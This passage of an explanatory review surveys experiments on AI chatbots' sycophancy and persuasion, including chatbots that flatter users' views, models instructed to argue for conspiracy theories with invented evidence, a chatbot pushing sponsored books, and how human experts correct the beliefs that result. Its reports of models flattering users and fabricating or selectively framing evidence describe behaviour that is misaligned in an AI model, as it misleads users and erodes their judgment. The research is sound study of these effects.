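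On a scale from 1 to 7, people who got the agreeing reply rated themselves more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes, and by 1.04 points (about 17% of the scale's range) in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. The effects may have been smaller in real disputes because people know far more about their own disputes than a chatbot does. Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a significant difference to these judgments.

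The chatbot that did not agree, however, disapproved of what the person had done rather than staying neutral. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap could therefore come from agreement making people feel more justified, from disapproval making them feel less justified, or from both. If most of the gap came from disapproval, the result would be encouraging for experts, since it would mean that people listen when someone contradicts them.

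Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants in all, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The chatbot validated the views of one group, questioned those of another, and had no special instructions for the third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5, a newer model, and covered abortion, immigration and health care.

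Chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People also preferred the agreeing chatbots, which left them with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some chatbots give one-sided facts and others only validate or dispute what people said. The facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme and certain, and the validation for people's enjoyment. This fits the earlier evidence that factual claims drive much of a chatbot's persuasive effect. It also suggests that a chatbot that stopped flattering people could still make their existing views more extreme if it kept choosing facts to suit them.

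### Discussing a mistake without correcting it

Beliefs about investing sometimes have a right answer that an expert could supply, while political attitudes and quarrels with friends rarely do. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), people rated common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100 without being told that they were misconceptions. Each person then explained why the one they had rated highest seemed convincing.

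In the second of their three experiments, the researchers assigned people to one of four activities and compared how their ratings changed. They also counted how many people became entrenched, meaning they moved at least five points further toward the misconception. The final analysis covered 721 people.

| Activity | Average change, compared with the unrelated task | Share who became entrenched |
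|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to correct the misconception | 49 points lower | About 8% |
| Chatbot told only to discuss it | No significant difference | 27.6% |
| Writing out their own reasons | No significant difference | About 20% |
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |

On average, discussing a misconception with a chatbot achieved no more than writing about it alone. The two right-hand columns show that many more people became entrenched after the discussion, yet the average barely moved. This is probably because the discussion also lowered other people's ratings, which canceled out the increases. When Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about these misconceptions, it sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed with the same statement, so some people may have talked to a chatbot that supported their mistake while others talked to one that questioned it.

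The researchers suggest that a chatbot can also make a belief seem respectable just by discussing it without objecting. That could explain why entrenchment was significantly more common after the discussion than after people wrote out their reasons alone. But they did not test this explanation, and the model sometimes agreed outright, which could also explain the result.

They also conclude that conversation alone does not correct misconceptions, but the experiment can't fully support this. According to their methods, only the chatbot instructed to correct people held a conversation of several turns. They also excluded people who had not sent it at least three relevant messages, which helps explain why they dropped 24% of that group but only 1% of the group whose chatbot discussed the misconception. Those who remained were probably more engaged, so the 49 points may overestimate the effect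 the correcting chatbot would have on everyone. The comparison between discussing a belief and writing about it does not have this problem, because the researchers kept nearly everyone in both groups.

### Whether agreement handicaps the expert

A doctor who contradicts a patient after a chatbot has agreed with her seems to be at a disadvantage, partly because the patient is now more confident. Suppose she is 60% sure that she has reflux, and the chatbot raises this to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the doctor's disagreement divides her odds by three, as in the earlier worked example, she is still 57% sure. Had she never asked the chatbot, the same disagreement would have taken her from 60% to 33%.

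She gives the doctor the same weight in both cases, so she is not resisting the correction. She ends up 24 points more convinced because she started from a higher point. The retained share does not capture this. It is (57 − 60) / (80 − 60), or −0.15, which would suggest that the doctor had completely succeeded. Rathje and colleagues found that agreement made people more certain, which supports this version of the argument.

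As with the ten claims in the worked example, she could discount the chatbot's support if she realized that it would have agreed with almost anything. But people are bad at noticing this bias. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Sharma and colleagues' participants did not rate the agreeing chatbot as more biased than the neutral one to a statistically significant degree, but they did notice when a chatbot leaned against them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people often called a chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed them. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even an ideally rational user of an agreeing chatbot can still spiral into false confidence.

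If people see disagreement as bias, they might also trust a doctor less for contradicting them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, which allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. On the seven-point scale, agreement raised trust in the adviser's ability and integrity by 0.68 points each. Believing that the adviser was human raised trust in their ability by 0.56 points and in their integrity by 1.09. If these effects add up, a person who disagrees would seem about as capable as an AI that agrees, and more honest.

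People's willingness to come back shows a slightly different pattern. Agreement raised it by 0.96 points and a human source by 0.67, so an agreeing AI would score slightly higher than a disagreeing human. The differences are small, and the human adviser was only "another person", whereas a doctor would presumably start with more trust. Still, the results are consistent with a patient who believes her doctor but asks the chatbot again next time.

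The chatbot's omissions could even help the doctor. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A patient who has heard only reasons for reflux may never have considered that burning when she climbs stairs could point to her heart, so the doctor can tell her something new. In the invented case, however, the chatbot had already answered that point.

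Of the experiments on agreement, only the one by Sharma and colleagues showed people an opposing view after a chatbot had agreed with them. These people favored the article on their own side by 2.44 points, compared with 1.84 for users of the neutral chatbot. This fits the argument, but it is weak evidence about doctors for the reasons already given.

The financial experiments show that contradiction can work very well when it comes with reasons. The correcting chatbot, which drew on explanations from finance professors, lowered belief in the misconceptions that people had rated highest, and in a separate experiment the change lasted at least ten days. But these people had not first heard another adviser agree with them. In the third experiment, arguments pitched below a person's level of financial knowledge corrected their belief by about 29 points less than arguments that matched it, and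 people thought the chatbot less competent. Arguments pitched above their level worked about as well as matched ones. A doctor who is short of time and oversimplifies may therefore be less persuasive than one who gives the patient a slightly difficult explanation.

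## Experiments that set AI against human experts and advisers

The patient in the invented case gets two explanations, one from a chatbot and one from a doctor. Researchers have compared these sources by having people rate written answers from each, by changing only an answer's stated author, and by having chatbots and humans compete in live conversation. AI has done well in most of these comparisons, though people who rate it highly do not always follow its advice.

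### Written answers from doctors and from AI

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 also answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers then classed 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

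In one experiment, 96 adults each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' answers in the first three rows. The low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' in any row. In a separate experiment, 98 people tried to tell which answers came from a doctor and were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

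The doctors may have lost some credibility because of how they wrote. Their answers were about as long as the AI's, but readers found them harder to understand. One doctor began by copying out the patient's whole question. Another was asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, and replied clearly that it would not, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung that needs draining. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed".

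The "low accuracy" label is also milder than it sounds, because an answer could receive it if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". These physicians knew they were judging AI. Six other physicians, who rated the doctors' and the AI's answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the low-accuracy answers might therefore have passed a blind review. This may be partly why readers did so much better in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, where some of the inaccurate answers were plainly wrong.

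Other studies have found a similar preference for AI answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to early 2025. Only four had results that could be combined, and in those, AI answers scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy than doctors' answers (1.02, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.60). In the best-known study, by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of physicians on an internet forum in 78.6% of evaluations. But ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52.

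Physicians did better in two of the other studies. Evaluators of answers about autism in China preferred the physicians' answers to ChatGPT's by 46.9% to 34.9%. In a study of bowel disease, ChatGPT and specialists scored about the same for empathy overall, but ChatGPT did worse on excerpts from consultations with several turns, which resemble an appointment more than a single question does.

The review also describes a study by Armbruster and colleagues in which patients could not identify the few ChatGPT answers that physicians considered potentially harmful. The physicians found more potentially harmful advice in the human experts' answers, so this is a weakness in patients' judgment more than a danger specific to AI. None of the review's ten studies was a randomized trial, and none tracked patients' trust over time or examined what happens when patients discover that an AI was wrong.

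### The name on the answer

Readers in many of these comparisons did not know which answers came from AI, whereas a patient using a chatbot does, and could judge its answers less favorably as a result.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) isolated the effect of the stated source of medical advice. They gave 2,280 people the same four medical dialogues, telling some that the advice came from a physician, others that it came from an AI, and the rest that it came from a physician working with AI. The last description was true, because a physician had edited answers from ChatGPT.

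People rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a physician alone had written it. The differences were small, at just under 0.3 standard deviations in the first of the two experiments. In the second, people were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved, even under a physician's supervision. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

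At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. About as many did so when the advice was attributed to an AI (18.5%) as when it was attributed to a physician (19.3%). People can evidently think slightly less of AI advice and still be curious to try it.

Physicians may have a similar bias, judging by those who rated AI answers lower when they knew the source. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* adds weaker evidence. In that study, mental health clinicians did no better than about chance at guessing whether advice came from an expert or an AI, and they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. But they may have assumed that experts wrote the advice they already liked, which would produce the same pattern without any bias.

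*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) reports that people found advice more credible when it came from a human nurse than from an AI, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. Counterintuitive advice was at a particular disadvantage when the risk was high. This could be a problem for the patient's doctor, because heartburn is a more intuitive explanation than heart trouble after a heavy dinner.

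*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) measured how far advice changes a belief, which ratings of advice do not show. The study included 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject. Each had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

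The "expert" label did not specify that the partner was human. In their comments afterward, 45% of the people in that group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

In a later experiment, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026) found that the label did matter. They had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was human. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so medical authority cannot explain the difference. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

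Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, excluding them would have made the human label look more effective, because nobody in the AI group was excluded for that reason. The excluded people were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers could not check how persuadable they were. Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons their result differs from Boissin's: health matters more to people personally, and people may have grown warier of AI between the two studies.

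Neither experiment suggests that people resist a correction because it comes from a human. If the doctor could give the patient the same facts as a chatbot, in the same order and with the same patience, she should be at least as persuasive. If she is at a disadvantage, it is more likely because she has ten minutes and cannot recall every relevant fact at once.

A chatbot can also become less persuasive when people distrust it for a specific reason. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), the stronger experimental treatment made people less likely to call the chatbot persuasive (*d* = −0.31) but reduced their general trust in AI chatbots by only about a third as much (*d* = −0.10).

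### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Labels do not explain much of AI's success. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can match AI when they write their own arguments and have strong reasons to try. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

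| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, with £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes and a week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
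| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes and bonuses, and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | The same, with about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies that everyone would discuss. In their coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

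The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this mostly to information density, which fell from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12 when the AI was limited. The coached debaters appear to have made fewer than five, since the 1.6 claims they added were a 54% increase. The limited AI used more than twice as many claims as the debaters to achieve the same effect, so either the debaters chose their claims better or they had some other advantage that partly made up for having fewer. The limits changed both length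 and speed, so it is unclear how much each mattered.

The people being persuaded were poor judges of whether the claims were true. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05) to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies a median of ten months after their conversations.

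| | Just after the conversation | At recontact | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still detectable. The remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had arranged no correction in the meantime, so this is again ordinary fading. Much less of the AI's effect would have faded by the next day, when the patient sees her doctor.

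AI also outperformed canvassers in the fourth experiment, which measured donations. Eighteen of them came from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

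These humans were experts at persuasion, and only some of them had spent even a day studying the subject. Doctors, by contrast, know far more medicine than a champion debater who has prepared for eight hours, but few have trained to win arguments. Patients also have reason to defer to a doctor's knowledge, whereas most of the policy questions had no expert answer.

The format may have favored the AI, too. The experimenters disabled copying and pasting, and people could not begin typing until their partner had replied. A doctor in an office can speak, which is much faster than typing, and can examine the patient. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their persuaders were strangers, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as doctors who message their patients.

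### Trusted advice that changed no donations

An AI adviser can also make a much better impression than a human one without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, they discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or had no discussion. The human advisers were not experts, and nobody had asked them or the chatbot to argue for a particular amount.

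People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (*d* = 0.91). The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, although the conversations between humans lasted about a minute longer. But people who had talked to the chatbot planned to donate £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. These differences were not statistically significant.

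One reason may be that the chatbot went along with people. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When it suggested an amount for the charity, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers had the model make the decision without a user, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts.

Claude raised donations in the canvassing experiment, where it was instructed to do so. Together, the two experiments suggest that long answers and high trust do little to change behavior unless the AI is pushing in some direction. The patient's chatbot falls in between, because nobody told it to persuade her, but it settled on a diagnosis and defended it when she objected.

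Maier and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of a few pounds, since each group had only about 140 people. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, despite a promise that the study involved no deception, but the main results were the same among that 64%. Donations also depend on how generous people are, which advice may hardly change, whereas a patient who wants to know what is wrong with her has more reason to let an adviser change her mind.

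### When a doctor and an AI disagree

Most of these people heard from only one adviser. In Chen and colleagues' "Dr. Alex" experiment, participants heard from two. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, a common form of talking therapy, and an AI assistant then agreed or disagreed. Participants doubted the doctor and the treatment when the assistant disagreed, and found the recommendation more credible when it agreed.

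According to Penn State, both effects appeared only when participants saw Dr. Alex as humanlike, which more than half of them did. Doubt after disagreement was especially strong among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot, so the experiment set one AI against another. The researchers used a chatbot because it would have been impractical to have human doctors give dozens of patients the same consultation. But a real doctor has qualifications, an examination room and perhaps years of acquaintance with the patient, all of which might protect the doctor's credibility when an AI disagrees. The experiment also had only 135 participants, so some of its findings depend on subgroups with few people.

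Patients may react differently when an AI contradicts a real human expert. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewees described trusting a chatbot less when it conflicted with their physician.

How people judge an expert who disagrees with AI also depends on what each recommends. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025) reports an experiment on disagreements between AI and radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Participants thought worse of a radiologist who found less than the AI and recommended less testing. On average, they did not penalize one who found more and recommended more testing. However, participants who generally want as much medical care as possible agreed with this radiologist, while those who prefer as little as possible strongly disagreed.

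In the invented case, the doctor wants more tests than the chatbot recommended, so most patients would probably not hold the disagreement against her. She would have a harder time if the chatbot had warned of heart trouble and she had to explain that it was only reflux. Patients who dislike medical care might react the opposite way and welcome the chatbot's explanation, partly because it lets them stay at home.

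A doctor who consults an AI in front of the patient to settle such a dispute could lose some of the patient's trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults judged descriptions of physicians, some of whom used AI. On a five-point scale, their willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 when the description didn't mention AI and 3.16 when the physician used it for diagnosis. They also rated physicians who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if the AI only helped with administration.

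### An expert who speaks second

Almost none of these experiments put the human in the position of a doctor correcting what an AI has already told a patient. Debaters and canvassers tried to persuade people who had not first heard an AI argue the opposite. No doctor told the readers of written answers that the AI answer they had liked was wrong. Dr. Alex spoke before the AI assistant, so the participants had no earlier chatbot explanation to give up.

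The separate effects may not predict the result of the missing contest, in which an AI persuades someone and a human then argues the other way. Among the people they contacted again, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 points for humans. If the second effect simply cancelled part of the first, the person would keep 5.6 points of added agreement, a retained share of 5.6 / 12.9, or about 0.43.

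This calculation assumes that the human has the same effect on someone an AI has just convinced as on someone who has heard nothing. The effect might be smaller if the AI has already answered the human's best objection, as the chatbot did with the stairs. It might also be larger, because a day-old belief may be easier to change than one held for years. A subject expert may also do much better than a debater, for the reasons already given. We can't tell which of these is true from the separate effects.

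*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer, although its human advisers were ordinary participants. In the fourth experiment, people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with a right answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-5 or another person, who had been told to argue for a particular answer. After each discussion, they saw which answer was correct. Overall, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers.

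On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with an answer the participant had been confident in (about 90% on average). Half of these answers were right.

| Adviser on the last question | Succeeded when arguing for the right answer | Succeeded when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Another person | 65% | 33% |

When the adviser had the right answer, the discussion amounted to correcting a participant's confident mistake. The human advisers succeeded in about two thirds of these cases, although they had no special knowledge and the experimenters had assigned their side regardless of what they believed. This is encouraging for doctors, but the participants had made these mistakes on their own, without a chatbot explaining why their answer was right. Having the right answer seemed to help the human advisers more than it helped GPT-5, but the difference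 was not statistically significant.

The experiment also shows that an AI can win far less often when people find out that it has been wrong. GPT-5 won the last discussion 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier ones, but 55% of the time if it had been right in only two. The human advisers' record made little difference, as they won 51% of the time with four right and 45% with two.

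The AI's past errors reduced its influence only when people had seen the correct answers. On the last question of Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a chatbot tried to talk people out of a correct answer they were confident in. Among people who had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among people who had not seen them, it succeeded 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong. These people had some sense of its errors, since in the earlier discussions it had persuaded them less often when it argued for wrong answers than for right ones. But they did not rely on it less on the last question.

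A doctor who tells a patient that the chatbot was wrong gives her some of the information that Jones and colleagues' participants received. But the participants saw the correct answer on the screen and had no reason to doubt it. Until the test results arrive, the patient has only the doctor's word that the chatbot was wrong.

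## Experiments that correct a belief an AI has produced

A few researchers have let an AI persuade people of something false and then corrected the false belief, which the contests between AI and humans did not do. One correction more than reversed the AI's effect, but another left more than half of it in place.

### Correction by conversation

The largest of these projects uses a method first developed to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence they saw for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory over three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their reasons and told to change their minds. The others discussed a neutral topic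 with the same model.

The conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral one in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, belief was still as low ten days and two months later, whereas most of the improvement from Chae, Groeling and Song's fact-checks disappeared within two weeks. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false. The researchers have since deposited *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a "data-only correction archive" for the study, but they still cite the original effect sizes in later work.

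Participants in these experiments already held their beliefs when they joined, so the results show how well a chatbot can correct an error, not how hard it is to correct an error that a chatbot produced. Correcting one belief also may not help people recognize other errors. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged items more accurately with a chatbot's help, but over four weeks they became less accurate at judging new items on their own.

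### A belief raised and then lowered

Costello and colleagues later used the same kind of conversation to argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. About half talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for the theory, and the rest to one instructed to argue against it. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and Study 2 used the ordinary version. The instructions in both studies allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

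Everyone whose chatbot had argued for the theory then received a two-stage correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the false claims one by one. Afterward, they rated their belief a third time.

| | Study 1 (1,092 people) | Study 2 (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
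| Change after a chatbot argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change during the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief, compared with baseline | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Retained share | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| Change after a chatbot argued against the theory (the other group) | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third because the researchers adjusted some of the figures for people's starting beliefs. The retained share is the third row divided by the first, so in Study 1 it is −5.8 / 13.6. One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. Their confidence rose to 99% after the chatbot offered fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

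This is the best evidence against the idea that a belief is hard to remove simply because a chatbot produced it. But these people had held the beliefs for only minutes and had started out unsure.

Ending below baseline also does not prove that the misleading conversation had no lasting effect. People who heard only a correction might have ended even lower, and the closest comparison group is those whose chatbot argued against the theory. In Study 1, that group finished 12.1 points below baseline, while people who heard the misleading case and then the correction finished 5.8 points below. The 6.3-point gap is 46% of what the misleading chatbot had added. In Study 2, the gap was 9.7 points, or 82%.

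These percentages are probably too high. The chatbot arguing against the theory could use any argument, whereas the correcting chatbot was limited to rebutting false claims. The correcting chatbot might therefore have lowered a newcomer's belief by less than 12 points. Giving one group the correction without the misleading conversation would have shown whether it did.

The correcting chatbot also had advantages that a doctor lacks. It received a full transcript of the first conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, which showed exactly which claims to answer. The participants had also already accepted that they had probably seen false claims. The patient's doctor knows only what the patient remembers to tell her about the reflux conversation, and nobody instructed that chatbot to deceive.

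### Disclosure without a rebuttal

Costello and colleagues measured belief only after both stages of the correction, so the disclosure may have caused some of the effect. A shopping experiment gives some idea of the effect of disclosure alone. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored" but did not tell most participants. When they instructed the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of people using a search engine that ranked them near the top.

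Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% in each group kept the book. They chose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and most of those who had kept their book did so again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among people whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books, and by about one point among search engine users.

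The comparison with false beliefs is loose because a sponsored book can still be worth reading, so keeping one was not necessarily a mistake. The five-point figure also covers everyone in those groups, including people who had picked a book the chatbot had not promoted. Still, learning that an adviser had a motive gave people no new information about the book itself, and few changed their minds.

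### What people thought of the misleading chatbot

In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants rated their chatbot before the correction, and the misleading chatbot scored better on most measures. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They also said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after talking to the misleading chatbot. Study 2 gave similar results.

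One likely reason is that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a chatbot that argued for the theory agreed with part of what they already thought. However, in the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies, which includes only conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, participants rated the chatbot arguing against the theory 0.23 standard deviations higher. The paper does not explain the conflict, so it is unclear which kind of chatbot people generally prefer.

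The experiment shows that the belief was easy to correct. However, nobody rated the first chatbot again after learning that it had misled them, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have gone back to it with their next question.

### Misleading people with true statements

In Study 3, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The instruction had little effect on the chatbot arguing against the theory, which still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

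Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the chatbot did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for the theory, it made no real attempt to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in Study 2.

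The chatbot could mislead people without lying, by choosing facts that suggested the wrong conclusion and leaving out the context. In Study 2, where it was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

The patient's doctor faces this kind of problem. Most of what the chatbot told the patient about reflux is true in general, so the doctor would find few false statements to rebut. She would need to explain that burning brought on by exertion can also come from the heart, which the chatbot left out.

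### Four models with the same instructions

Study 4 had 1,272 participants and used four models that were among the most advanced at the time, though their developers have since released newer ones. The researchers kept each model's normal safeguards but again allowed it to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to | Claims that were false |
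|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and in some other conversations it refused. The other three models did as instructed. Of those three, Claude raised belief the most and made the smallest share of false claims, so the amount of lying does not explain which model persuaded best. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the finding that true statements can mislead.

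GPT-4o delivered every correction and again reversed the effect, although the four models that had done the persuading were newer and had written about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o had in Study 2. A corrector therefore does not need to be more advanced than the AI it corrects, at least when it has the transcript.

People were also cautious about repeating what the chatbot had convinced them of. Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. Claude and Grok each raised the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory by about nine points, though this increase could be due to chance. Chatbots that argued against the theory lowered this share by about 24 points. Perhaps people held their new beliefs too tentatively to defend them in public, which could also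 have made them easier to correct.

### A misleading article and a 77-word correction

Corrections worked less well in Spearing, Gile and colleagues' *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). Across two experiments, 1,223 Americans read an article instead of talking to a chatbot. The article, mostly written by ChatGPT, argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read something harmless. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with seven statements about economic policy.

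The first experiment tested two warnings. One was the line ChatGPT displayed at the time, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which people saw after the article. The other was a form of source inoculation. Before the article, people read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes make things up. Another group read a passage praising AI, which changed neither their trust in AI nor their reliance on the article.

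The second experiment used a new article with seven misleading arguments, supported by invented experts and statistics. It tested a longer inoculation and a 77-word debunking, separately and together. The debunking said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and briefly gave the main criticisms of trickle-down economics, but it did not go through the seven arguments one by one.

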